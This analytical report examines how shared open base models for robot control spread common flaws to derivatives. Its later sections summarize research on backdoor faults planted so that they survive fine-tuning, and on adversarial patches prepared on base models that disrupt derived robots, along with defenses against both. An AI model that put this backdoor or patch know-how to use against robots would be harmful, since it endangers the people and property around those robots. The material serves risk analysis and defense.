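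The share also depends on which robots are counted. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, of which 50 run a VLA and 30 of those use the same base. That base has 60% of the VLA robots but 3% of the whole fleet. The chance that two robots drawn at random both use it, s², is 0.36 among the VLA robots and 0.0009 across the fleet. A share of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, might be realistic among makers that build on open models. It looks far too high for all robots in use today, because few deployments are documented and some makers use something else.

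### Do free weights narrow the choice?

The argument that open weights concentrate the market depends on base models being expensive to train. The number of published models suggests that cost is less of a barrier for robots than for chatbots. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six open models, and two of its four VLAs were the Unitree and Xiaomi models. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared fourteen: eight VLAs, a related model called VLA-JEPA and five world action models. Kadam and Parsa also cover several from China, including LingBot-VLA, trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data, and Qwen-VLA, which handles manipulation and navigation.

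Training a competing model can also be cheap. VLA-Adapter, which Kadam and Parsa include in their survey, has half a billion parameters and trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. It trains this quickly because it starts from a public vision-language model and skips the usual pretraining on robot data. However, its best results come from simulation, and Kadam and Parsa warn that the simulated benchmarks test much less than real use does, so a robot maker might reasonably not trust such a model in a customer's kitchen.

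Having more models to choose from doesn't help much if most makers pick the same one. The chance that two randomly chosen robots have the same base is the sum of the squared shares:

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If fourteen base models each had an equal share of robots, the chance that two randomly chosen robots were built on the same model would be 7%. If one model had 60% and the other thirteen split the rest equally, the chance would be 37%, and 36 of those 37 points would come from pairs built on the leading model. Adding ten small competitors would hardly change the result unless they reduced the leader's share.

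The available download counts suggest unequal use. LeRobot offers X-VLA, another open model, alongside π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA. Hugging Face's *XVLA* listed about 1,970 downloads for the base version in March 2026, while π0 and π0.5 each had more than 20,000 in August 2026.

Competitions could be a better guide, because they show which base model teams choose when they are trying to win. If the top entries all started from π0.5, for example, makers would have a strong reason to follow them. A comparison would need to cover several competitions, since one organizer might give every team the same starter model. *SmolVLA HSR V1* is a version of SmolVLA that ashley77 fine-tuned on 388,000 episodes from a mobile manipulation challenge at ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference, but this one model doesn't show what the winning teams used.

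Counting models by name can also mislead. NVIDIA has repeatedly changed the backbone of GR00T, which Kadam and Parsa trace from Eagle-2 in N1 to Eagle 2.5 in N1.5, and then to two versions of another model, Cosmos-Reason, in N1.6 and N1.7. NVIDIA also doubled the depth of the action head in N1.6 and halved it again in N1.7. A robot built on N1 and one built on N1.7 might therefore share fewer flaws than two robots built on the same release, so an estimate of s should treat the releases separately.

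Models with different names can also share training data. AI World, which analyzes Hugging Face's figures, reports that people downloaded NVIDIA's 2025 robotics datasets more than 9 million times. Base models trained on the same data can have the same gaps, which a low share for any one base model would not reveal.

### One library for many models

Hugging Face's LeRobot library may affect both which base model developers choose and what else their robots share. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced that GR00T N1.7 was available in LeRobot and presented the partnership as a link between NVIDIA's 3 million robotics developers and Hugging Face's 16 million AI builders. Those figures count potential users, many of whom will never use GR00T.

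When several base models work with the same data format and training commands, a maker can try another one without rebuilding everything around it. This could spread robots across more base models, but switching still takes work. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* rated the setup effort as medium to high for π0.5 and high for GR00T N1.7 and the Unitree and Xiaomi models. A small maker that already has one of them running may not want to repeat that work for a slightly better score.

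All these robots also share the library. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that the weights don't fully determine what a robot does. Software has to prepare the camera images and turn the model's output into values the motors can use. If an update to a shared library got one of those conversions wrong, robots with different base models could start making the same mistake on the same day.

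### From a download to a working robot

Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at the agricultural robotics company Four Growers, argues that a robot model is much harder to use than a language model. When Meta released its Llama language models, other teams already had the software to run them. With a robot model, a controller must turn the output into motion that the particular machine can perform safely. The model may output a new movement a few times a second, while an industrial controller typically corrects the motors about a thousand times a second.

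Computing power is a more basic obstacle. Running a model from openpi takes more than 8 GB of graphics memory, and fully fine-tuning it takes 70 GB. Kadam and Parsa found that every main model whose developers named their hardware ran on a desktop or data-center processor, and that only systems that did most of their computing elsewhere used the small computers built into robots. A maker that downloads π0.5 may therefore need to redesign its robot to carry the computer.

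After a robot is installed, someone may bump a camera, a gripper may wear down or dirt may build up over weeks of shifts. Jayaraj calls these changes site drift, and they mean that a robot that passed its acceptance test is no longer doing quite the same job. One of his examples is a small four-legged robot that turned right cleanly but dragged its feet when it turned left. Its code was symmetrical, but its legs had come to rest in slightly different positions, so the same command put a different load on each side.

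If Jayaraj is right, relatively few downloads lead to robots in regular service, which keeps s low for now. Local problems should also make robots built on the same base model fail at different times. A worn gripper in one factory doesn't cause a failure in another, and Jayaraj notes that a fault on one production line often doesn't apply to the next.

Adjusting a robot's controller offers less protection against a flaw in the base model. If the model mislocates the rim of a clear tumbler, a well-adjusted controller will move the gripper accurately to the wrong place in every kitchen where the model is used.

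Local problems can also make a shared flaw harder to find. Jayaraj recommends that technicians compare a failed cycle with the last good one before they blame the model, since the cause is often mundane. This is sensible for a single robot, but if four makers each find a slightly shifted camera and stop there, none of them will learn that the other three makers' robots have been breaking the same kind of glass.

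## How much of the base model survives a maker's own retraining?

Nobody has directly measured the inheritance rate, r, which is how often commercial derivatives keep a flaw of their base model. The closest evidence comes from research on which parts of a model change during retraining, and from an experiment that put a known fault into several base models and checked whether it remained after retraining. Retraining usually changes the vision and language parts very little, and a fault there can survive almost intact.

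### Six ways to make a derivative

A maker who **trains only the action head** freezes the backbone, so the backbone's parameters stay exactly as downloaded. This is the default for SmolVLA, where Shukor and colleagues train about 100 million of the model's 450 million parameters. *Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101 Multi-Task Manipulation*, by justinstrong, adapts π0.5 to a cheap arm in the same way, using 10,155 episodes of 215 tasks.

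The fraction left unchanged depends on the size of the action head. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, give the sizes for the π and GR00T models:

| Base model | All parameters | Action head | Unchanged if only the head trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3.50 billion | 578 million | 83% |
| π0.5 | 3.62 billion | 693 million | 81% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | about 100 million | 78% |
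| GR00T N1.7 | about 3 billion | 1.62 billion | about 46% |

To train a low-rank adapter, the maker freezes a large parameter matrix, W, and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 262,000, which is 1.6% as many.

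OpenVLA derivatives often combine adapters with a new action head. DexVerse, a benchmark for robot hands, trained rank-32 adapters on OpenVLA for 3,000 steps to control a simulated hand with 28 joint movements. It followed the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, which replaces OpenVLA's discrete movement tokens with continuous values. Kadam and Parsa report that this recipe raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO, a common set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1% and made the model 26 times as fast.

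DexVerse then merged the adapters into the backbone. Merging can change nearly every number in an adapted matrix, so a simple file comparison would make the model look entirely new, even though the change can be described with 1.6% as many numbers as the matrix contains.

**Full fine-tuning** lets every parameter change. Chand and Villa Floran used it as their default for π0 and π0.5, which they took from openpi, and for four GR00T models. It needs much more memory than training the head alone, and it doesn't guarantee that every part of the model changes much.

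In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. The developer chooses which parameters training can change. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human experts. In tests on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. So practice can remove flaws, at least those the robot encounters while practicing.

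Reinforcement learning can also leave most of a model's behavior unchanged. 机器之心's *逼近GPT-6 Astra！韩松团队让Qwen3.8-27B在5090上操作机械臂，现已开源* (2026) covers PEAR, an MIT project that trained a general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-27B, entirely in simulation to control robots. The trained model completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, up from none before training. Its scores on nine general tests, in areas such as math and programming, hardly changed, so its general weaknesses may have survived the training too.

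A maker that replaces the backbone takes the vision and language parts from another model but keeps the design of the action head and the robot recordings. The action head must then learn to use the new backbone's features, which takes far more training than an adapter does.

A maker that trains from scratch starts with random parameters, including those that process images and language, so no flaw can pass directly from an earlier model's weights.

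### A mobile robot built on SmolVLA

The SmolVLA derivative from the mobile manipulation challenge was made with the lightest method. Its maker, ashley77, trained 99.9 million of the base model's 450 million parameters, all in the action head. The other 350 million, or 78%, were unchanged from the download.

The new robot differed a lot from the simple arms in SmolVLA's original training data. It had one camera on its head and another on its hand. The model also received 20 readings of joint positions, hand position and the forces on the hand, and it produced 11 movement values at each step. Training took about 13.3 hours on two data-center processors.

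If another maker used the same recipe for a kitchen robot, both robots would have identical vision encoders, which would turn the same camera image into the same tokens. If those tokens barely distinguished a clear tumbler from the table behind it, training on 388,000 more recordings would not improve them, because the recipe does not change the encoder. Shukor and colleagues also kept the backbone frozen when they trained SmolVLA itself, so the problem would date back to SmolVLM-2, the general vision-language model they started with.

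However, the 78% figure is not an estimate of r. If the backbone always places the tumbler's rim four centimeters too far to the left, a new action head could learn to correct for that from enough successful grasps. If the mistake was in the original action head, it might disappear even though 78% of the model stays the same. The fraction of parameters that changed was also a poor guide to how often systems failed together in the image and text experiments by Bommasani and colleagues.

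### Which parts move

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares models part by part before and after fine-tuning. Its method, INFUSE, uses three measures of change.

The first is the average absolute difference between the old and new parameters. For a part of the model with N parameters,

D = (1/N) · Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

Some parameters affect the model's errors much more than others, so the second measure gives those more weight. For each parameter, the team estimated its Fisher information, F, from the average squared gradient, which reflects how strongly the training error responds to a small change in that parameter:

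D_F = (1/N) · Σ |θ_after − θ_before| · √F

For example, if two parameters both move by 0.01 but have Fisher values of 4 and 0.0001, they contribute 0.02 and 0.0001 to the sum.

The third measure compares what a part of the model computes. The team fed the same inputs to the old and new versions and recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers that the part passes on. They then calculated

A = 1 − CKA(H_before, H_after)

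where CKA is a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations, and H is the set of activations from one version. If A is 0, the two sets have the same structure by this measure, even if individual parameters have changed.

Zhou and colleagues combined the three measures into one score for each part of the model by taking logarithms, rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them with equal weights. They scored OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning on four groups of LIBERO tasks and on recordings from a real robot. Parameters changed 100 to 1,000 times less in the vision encoder, the language model and the layer connecting them than in the action head and the layer that processes the robot's own position.

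Part of this gap may come from the training recipe. In the DexVerse version, training has to build a new action head, while the backbone changes only through adapters. Wherever makers follow that pattern, the head will change much more than the backbone. The ratio could differ for a fully fine-tuned π0.5.

A small change can also matter. Chand and Villa Floran tested this by freezing the backbone of models they would otherwise have fully fine-tuned. On LIBERO's longest tasks, π0.5 fell from 98% success to 47%, and π0 fell from 85% to 30%. Both also lost 23 percentage points on an easier group of tasks. GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 changed by −6 to +1 points.

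Chand and Villa Floran's explanation is that NVIDIA kept the GR00T backbone largely frozen during the original training, so its action head learned to work with fixed features. Physical Intelligence trained the backbone and action head of the π models together, and the two seem to need to adapt together as well. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the model families also differ in their data and design.

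Given these results, a company that builds on GR00T can freeze the backbone to save memory and lose almost no performance, but its robots will then have exactly the same vision and language parts as those of any other company that does this. A company that builds on π0.5, however, has a good reason to retrain the backbone.

### Does a known fault survive?

Zhou and colleagues then tested directly whether a fault survives fine-tuning. They planted a fault that made a robot fail its task when a particular object, such as a blue mug, was in view. Next, they fine-tuned the faulty model, as an unsuspecting robot maker might, on recordings that showed neither the object nor the faulty behavior.

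They measured what was left with an attack success rate, which combines two comparisons with a normal model:

attack success rate = (1 − success of faulty model with object / success of normal model with object) × (success of faulty model without object / success of normal model without object)

The result cannot exceed 100%. The first factor is high if the object makes the faulty model fail, and the second is high if the model otherwise works about as well as a normal one, so that its owner would not notice the fault.

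On one group of LIBERO tasks, for instance, the faulty model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the object present, compared with 96.2% for the normal model. Without the object, the faulty model succeeded 95.6% of the time and the normal model 96.9%. The formula gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

The table shows the averages after clean fine-tuning. BadVLA is an earlier method of planting such faults.

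| Model and test | Task success without object | Task success with object | Attack success rate, INFUSE | Attack success rate, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95% | 3% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 91% | 8% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 41% | 1% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 28% | 5% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The π0.5 result is especially informative because π0.5 did so badly with a frozen backbone. Most of the fault's effect remained even when fine-tuning could change the parts containing it.

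The real-robot result is weaker than it appears from the 79.8% figure. The normal model completed only 29.3% of the tasks, so most attempts failed even without the planted fault. The object lowered the faulty model's success by 23 percentage points, compared with 92 points in the LIBERO test. The measure also counts every failed task equally, whether or not it would have caused harm.

The most useful comparison for estimating inheritance is between faults placed in different parts of the base model. With OpenVLA on LIBERO, a fault in the parts that barely change during fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 95.3% afterward. The rate was 42.2% when the fault was spread across the whole model and 10.8% when it was confined to the parts that change most.

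Even 10.8% overstates what remained in that last case. The fine-tuned model succeeded about 85% of the time without the object and 83% with it, so the object had little effect anymore. Most of the 10.8% reflects the model's generally worse performance, because the formula compares its success rate with that of a normal model, which succeeded more than 95% of the time.

So ordinary retraining can remove a flaw the maker never knew about, but a flaw in a stable part can survive the same retraining. This difference could greatly affect how often derivatives share failures. Suppose a base model has one flaw in its backbone and another in its action head, and that nine in ten derivatives keep the backbone flaw while one in ten keeps the action-head flaw. The chance that two derivatives chosen at random share the backbone flaw is 81%, compared with 1% for the action-head flaw.

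Using 95.3% as r for ordinary flaws would be a mistake, because Zhou and colleagues chose the fault's location so that it would survive. An accidental flaw has no chosen location and might be spread across the model, in which case the 42.2% result may be the closer comparison. The attack success rate also measures how strongly a fault still affects behavior, while r is the fraction of derivatives that keep the fault.

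The experiment does closely resemble the tumbler example in one respect, though. The clean recordings never showed the object that triggered the fault, so nothing in the training pushed the model to handle that object correctly. The four kitchen-robot companies likewise had no recordings of the new tumbler. A maker whose recordings include the triggering object might do much better.

Zhou and colleagues also tried general countermeasures after fine-tuning. The attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time when they heavily compressed the camera images or added noise to them, and 90.4% of the time when they reset up to 20% of the model's modules.

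### What it costs to be different

A maker that wants its model to differ more from the base model can collect more recordings, retrain more of the model or start from something else. Better base models need fewer recordings, so they make makers less likely to collect more.

Chand and Villa Floran measured the base model's effect in 120 fine-tuning runs, with more than 550,000 simulated attempts. π0.5 needed a fifth to a half as many demonstrations as π0 to reach the same success rate. On the longest tasks, π0.5 reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, compared with 49.8% for π0 with 100. The demonstrations were split across ten tasks, so 25 is about two or three per task.

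Newer models don't always need fewer demonstrations to adapt. With 25 demonstrations, GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 36% to 47% of attempts in the three easier groups of tasks, while N1.6 and N1.7 succeeded on 4.5% to 27.5%. With a full set of several hundred demonstrations, the three models' success rates were within a few percentage points of each other wherever results were available for all three.

Needing 50 recordings instead of several hundred is a great advantage for a small company, but a smaller set is more likely to miss a rare case. If one kitchen recording in a thousand shows a clear tumbler, a set of 432 recordings, the size of one full LIBERO training set, has about a 65% chance of not including one, and a set of 50 has a 95% chance.

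ashley77 also fine-tuned π0.5 for the same mobile robot, using 70,000 episodes (*Pi0.5 HSR V1*). This took about 21 hours on two processors, compared with 13.3 hours for SmolVLA, although it processed only an eighth as many training samples. π0.5 took nearly 13 times as long per sample. Both runs still used far less computing time than developing a base model does. Shukor and colleagues used about 30,000 processor-hours for the whole SmolVLA project, more than 1,000 times as many as fine-tuning SmolVLA for this robot took.

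A maker could keep the general vision-language backbone but skip the base model's training on robot data. Shukor and colleagues tested this with SmolVLA on three tasks using a real robot arm. The average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 51.7% without the robot pretraining and 78.3% with it. Robot pretraining raised the score from 40% to 90% on stacking and from 35% to 70% on sorting. On picking up a cube and placing it in a box, the version without robot pretraining did slightly better, at 80% compared with 75%.

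The benefit of robot pretraining therefore depends on the task. π0 shows the same pattern in simulation. On the LIBERO benchmark, it scored 86.0% with robot pretraining and 71.8% without. On Meta-World, it scored slightly higher without robot pretraining.

In *VLA Foundry*, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) released software that makes it easier to change a model's backbone or train one from scratch. They also released models trained each way. The team works at Toyota Research Institute, a robotics and AI laboratory with far more data than a typical startup.

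The model built from scratch started as a language model trained on 800 billion tokens of text. It was then given a new vision encoder and trained on 200 million captioned images. Finally, it was given an action head and trained on about 102 million robot samples, drawn repeatedly from 54,616 recorded episodes of 403 tasks. The other model used the same kind of action head and the same robot data, but its backbone was Qwen3-VL, a public model from Alibaba.

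On 16 simulated tasks, the Qwen version's success rate was about 23 percentage points higher than that of the best version trained from scratch, which performed roughly as well as Toyota's earlier closed model. Fine-tuning the Qwen version for individual tasks also improved it. On the same tasks, the from-scratch model did worse after general training and fine-tuning than after training on each task alone.

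Some of this advantage may come from size, since the Qwen version's vision component has more than four times as many parameters. Even so, these results give a company little reason to train its own backbone. Fine-tuning a finished model for one task used about 1 million samples. The general robot training used about 100 times as many, not counting the text and captioned images.

A maker that switched to Qwen would avoid flaws in π0.5's PaliGemma backbone but would share a backbone with every other maker that chose Qwen. Training from scratch doesn't guarantee independence either. The Toyota model was trained on public text and image datasets that anyone else can use, and it uses SmolVLM2's tokenizer.

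For a limited set of tasks, a maker may be able to avoid relying on a shared base model much more easily by using a small or unrelated one. Le Fil Robotique's *Les politiques robotiques compactes exigent des représentations visuelles fines* (2026) describes CoRP, a model with 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language backbone. CoRP succeeded on 97.0% of LIBERO attempts, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT. On a different set of simulated tasks, it succeeded on 75.8% of attempts, or 73.4% when the scenes varied randomly. There are no results from real robots.

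Makers can also download a base model with different origins. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter open-weight robot model whose backbone learned mostly from video. The model set a record on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Makers who use it avoid the cost of pretraining, but its size makes it harder to run on a small computer inside the robot. If half of π0.5's users switched to it and the two models had no flaws in common, a quarter as many pairs of robots would share a given π0.5 flaw.

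### Compressed versions of π0.5

Some derivatives exist mainly to save memory and time. Intel's *OpenVINO™ Optimization of Robotics VLA Model Pi0.5* explains how to round π0.5's stored values to 8-bit numbers, which take up less space. The conversion is meant to change the model's behavior as little as possible, so a flaw in π0.5 would probably survive it. Rounding could also add small errors.

Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models, went further with Ash-Droid and Ash-Libero. It announced them on December 4, 2026, in a Hugging Face post titled "Ash: a leading Physical AI model built for the edge". らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026) quotes the post as saying that the company made Ash by compressing π0.5 with its own technology, and that the models run in 40–50% less time with half the memory. Both are about 60% smaller than π0.5, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging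 Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). They fit on a small onboard robot computer where π0.5 ran out of memory under the company's test settings.

The Ash models also scored higher than π0.5 in simulation. Ash-Droid completed 30.8% of attempts at nine household tasks, compared with 20.5% for the original, and 41.8% of attempts at RoboLab's 120 tasks, compared with 30.6%. Ash-Libero scored 58.1% on tests that changed the scenes and instructions, compared with 53.7% for the original. EconoTimes reports that Multiverse attributed most of the household-task gain to training data rather than compression.

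Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article written by an AI model, separates the effect of compression from that of further fine-tuning. After compression and recovery training, but before further fine-tuning, Ash-Libero reportedly scored 53.9%, practically the same as the original's 53.7%.

Two models with equal scores may still make different mistakes. If Ash and π0.5 each fail on about 46% of attempts, they could fail on exactly the same ones or have no failures in common. Nobody has published a comparison of their individual failures, so whether Ash inherited π0.5's mistakes is untested. Multiverse could check by running both models on identical scenes, testing Ash once after compression alone and again after the additional training.

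The answer could matter to many robot makers, because a company that could not fit π0.5 into its robot can now use Ash, a smaller version under another name. If compression preserves π0.5's flaws, Ash would increase the number of robots that have them, even though a count of models by name would show more variety.

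## Does an attack prepared on the base model work on its derivatives?

An attacker can also exploit a flaw that survives retraining. Planting a fault like the one triggered by a blue mug requires tampering with the weights, but using an adversarial patch does not. A patch is an image, such as a sticker on a table, designed to disrupt a model when it appears in the robot's camera view. In simulation, a patch prepared on the published OpenVLA base model often disrupts derivatives that the attacker has never seen, but the effect on π0 has been much smaller.

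### From a base model to its derivatives

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called EDPA on versions of OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 fine-tuned for LIBERO's simulated tasks. One experiment used patches prepared on the base models alone, each covering about 5% of the camera image. The table shows average failure rates across LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

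| Derivative | No patch | Random-noise patch | Patch prepared on the base model | Patch prepared on the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues report that the base-model patches raised failure rates by about 49.8, 26.98 and 9.3 percentage points over the rates without a patch.

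Any visually busy sticker would cause much of the increase. Random noise alone added 21 points for OpenVLA and accounted for about half of π0's small increase. Compared with noise, patches prepared on the base model added 28.4 points for OpenVLA, 15.5 for OpenVLA-OFT and 4.5 for π0, while patches prepared on the derivatives added 53.3, 50.5 and 26.7. An attacker with only the base model therefore got about 53% of the effect possible with the derivative's weights on OpenVLA, 31% on OpenVLA-OFT and 17% on π0. Keeping those weights private weakened the attack in all three cases, but proportionally least for OpenVLA's derivatives.

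Keeping the training recordings private seems to help less. When the team prepared patches with recordings from one group of tasks, the models still failed on 100%, 55% and 48% of attempts in the other three groups. When the patches were prepared with recordings from those same groups, they failed on 100%, 73% and 51%.

Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA's vision encoder relies too heavily on the appearance of robot arms, because an arm is visible in nearly every image it was trained on. OpenVLA-OFT would have inherited this reliance, although its developers added a wrist camera during fine-tuning. π0 was trained on wrist-camera images from the start. If this explanation is right, the weakness comes from the base model's training data, and adding a camera later removes only part of it.

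### Between recipes and between families

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch* to work on unfamiliar models. They prepared some patches on the published OpenVLA and others on a derivative fine-tuned for LIBERO, then tested both kinds on two OpenVLA-OFT variants and on π0. They call the first kind "physical" because OpenVLA was trained on real-world recordings, but all these tests took place in simulation.

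| Model tested | Failures without a patch | Patch from base OpenVLA | Patch from an OpenVLA derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 1.8% | 59.8% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 3.0% | 38.5% | 56.5% |
| π0 | 8.0% | 16.5% | 14.0% |

For both OpenVLA-OFT variants, the patch prepared on another derivative did more damage than the patch prepared on the base model. That derivative had learned from the same simulated environment as the models under attack, which probably made its patch more effective. A maker that uploads its own derivative might therefore expose other makers who work on similar tasks, even if they keep their models private.

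π0 is not built on OpenVLA, and its failure rate rose by only 6 to 8.5 points. Lu and colleagues looked for a reason why patches transfer at all by comparing two models' visual features for the same images. They fitted a linear formula that predicts one model's features from the other's, and it explained about 65% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.654). If such a formula holds, a patch that changes the first model's features must also change the second's:

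change in second model ≥ σ × change in first model − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the formula can stretch a change, and ε is an upper bound on the part the formula misses. If σ is close to zero or ε is large, the inequality guarantees nothing. An R² of 0.654 makes transfer plausible, but a maker can't use it to predict how often its robot will fail.

The team also tested patches on a real robot, and the robot failed all nine attempts, three at each of three tasks. They call this test qualitative and don't name the model that controlled the robot. So the test is evidence that patches can work outside simulation, but not that a shared base model caused the failures.

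Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got much stronger transfer in *VLA-Hijack*. They prepared patches on the base OpenVLA with real-world recordings and tested them in simulation on 12 models, four from each of three families. OpenVLA's derivatives failed on almost 100% of attempts, up from 26% without a patch. The failure rate rose from 5% to 74% for UniVLA, and from 8% to 18% for CronusVLA. With earlier attacks, the failure rate averaged only 18% to 21% across the same 12 models.

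Seven months after Xu and colleagues measured a 75% failure rate for OpenVLA, a better attack got past nearly all the protection that fine-tuning had seemed to provide, so the 75% was not a limit set by retraining. A robot maker's test results can go out of date in the same way, even if its robots never change.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* that UniVLA and OpenVLA both descend from Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model, so the UniVLA result does not show transfer to an unrelated model. Despite this shared ancestry, failure rates across the four UniVLA models ranged from 18% to 100%. Fu and colleagues did not test π0, GR00T or SmolVLA.

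All these attacks only try to make the robot fail. *TRAP* (2026) tested patches that steer a robot toward an action the attacker has chosen, and these lost more of their effect on related models. On MolmoAct, the attack's success rate fell from 48% on the fine-tuned version it was prepared for to 18% on the base version. Between two variants of another model, InstructVLA, it fell from 33% to 9%. In a real-robot test, an arm told to pick up a carrot picked up a knife instead in 5 of 15 attempts, but that patch was prepared for the model running the arm. On this evidence, an attacker who has only the base model is more likely to make many robots fail at their tasks than to make them all perform a chosen action.

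### Repairs can transfer too

Xu and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to produce nearly the same features whether or not a patch is in view. This reduced failures under EDPA from 100% to 65.8%, and failures with a random-noise patch from 46.7% to 27.2%. Failures without a patch rose slightly, from 25.3% to 26.8%. Under two older attacks, UADA and UPA, failures fell from about 97% to 78% and 61%, respectively. On the longest tasks, however, the retrained model still failed 91% of the time under EDPA.

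Makers with the same base model may be able to share such a repair. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, retrained the vision encoders of two OpenVLA-OFT derivatives in this way and recorded how the parameters changed. They then added a combination of these changes to two other derivatives. Success under attack rose from 22.2% to 95.4% on one group of tasks, and from 10.0% to 79.4% on the longest tasks, while success without a patch hardly changed. The method works because the derivatives' vision encoders started from the same weights, so a change to one parameter has a similar effect in each. A maker needs its own model's weights to apply the repair but doesn't have to retrain the model.

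The repair was weaker against an attacker who prepared new patches for the repaired models. The robots' task success fell to 81.2% and 46.6%. The repair may also fail against other kinds of attack. An OpenVLA derivative retrained against EDPA succeeded in 60.4% of attempts under EDPA, but in only 2.8% under a different attack. With another retraining method, SARF, the rates were 74.6% and 73.0%. If all makers adopted the same repair, their robots would share its remaining weaknesses. On a real arm with printed patches, the shared repair raised average task success from 20.3% to only 45.8%.

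*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defense that requires no retraining. It uses the robot's joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the image, then checks whether the model's visual features place it there. If they don't, the software makes the model ignore the suspicious part of the image. A real arm running OpenVLA completed 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defense. The check needs access to the model's internal features, which a maker has with open weights but usually not with a hosted model. It can also miss patches that hide the target object without affecting the model's visual features for the arm.

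### How many robots would see the patch?

A new tumbler spreads through ordinary sales, but somebody has to put a patch in front of each robot, so it is much harder to cause failures in many places at once with a patch. For patches, the calculation for a pair of robots must also include the chance that both encounter the patch in the same period. As an illustration, if an attacker gets stickers into one kitchen in a thousand, chosen at random, that chance is one in a million. If the image is part of a package design that reaches one kitchen in ten, it is one in a hundred. The chance of a joint failure is lower still, because both robots must also have the weakness.

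A hundred robots could see the same poster in a warehouse in one shift. But robots in one warehouse often come from one maker and run the same derivative, so they would fail together even if that maker had trained its model from scratch. A shared base model adds to the risk when robots from several makers see the same image, as they might in a hospital or a shopping center.

Cars are easier to reach as a group, since thousands of them can pass the same sign. Attacks also transfer better between driving models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches prepared for one driving model kept an average of 82% of their effect on models with other architectures. Transfer was generally higher between models with similar vision encoders, but it stayed above 73% even between dissimilar designs.

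The simulated tests may overstate what one sticker can do to a robot arm. For models with two cameras, Xu and colleagues placed a separate patch in each camera's image. Zhang and colleagues compared one patch with two on one OpenVLA-OFT derivative, using patches prepared for that model. The model failed in 11% of attempts with a patch in the main camera's image, 39% with one in the wrist camera's image and 78% with both. A sticker on a table might stay in the main camera's view but pass only briefly through the wrist camera's view.

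### Private weights and public relatives

A hosted model's weights are private, but an attacker may be able to study a related public model. Pang and colleagues tested a distantly related model, the general vision-language model from which developers had built the robot model. OpenVLA's failure rate was 31% without a patch, 51% with random noise and 67% with a patch prepared on Prismatic-7B, the model it was built on. For UniVLA, the figures were 7%, 32% and 54%. A company that built a hosted model on a public model could therefore be exposed even if it never released its own weights.

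The attack depended on choosing the right ancestor. Against OpenVLA, patches prepared on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model but a different vision encoder, caused a 56% failure rate. Patches prepared on PaliGemma did no better than random noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's ancestry would make it much harder to attack. But this may offer little protection, because developers choose from a fairly small number of popular backbones, and an attacker could try several.

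π0.5 was almost unaffected by patches from its own ancestor, PaliGemma. Its failure rate was 3.4% without a patch, 5.4% with noise and 6.4% with the ancestor's patch. Pang and colleagues give two likely reasons: Physical Intelligence changed much of PaliGemma during training, and π0.5's action head refines each movement over many steps, which may smooth out disturbances. Ancestry is not the only thing that matters, though. A patch prepared on OpenVLA raised π0.5's failure rate to 17%, more than any patch from π0.5's own ancestor did.

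Physical Intelligence might be able to protect its newer models by keeping their weights private while π0.5 remains public. No one has published tests of patches prepared on π0.5 against those models, but the weak transfer from base π0 to its derivative suggests that private weights would help. Patches can still disrupt π models, however. Wang and colleagues used the method from *VLA-Hijack* to prepare patches for π0 with recordings from one group of tasks, and π0's average success rate across all four groups fell from 92% to 21%. So the protection would depend on how much the newer models differ from π0.5, and it might be very small if they differ as little as OpenVLA's derivatives differ from OpenVLA.

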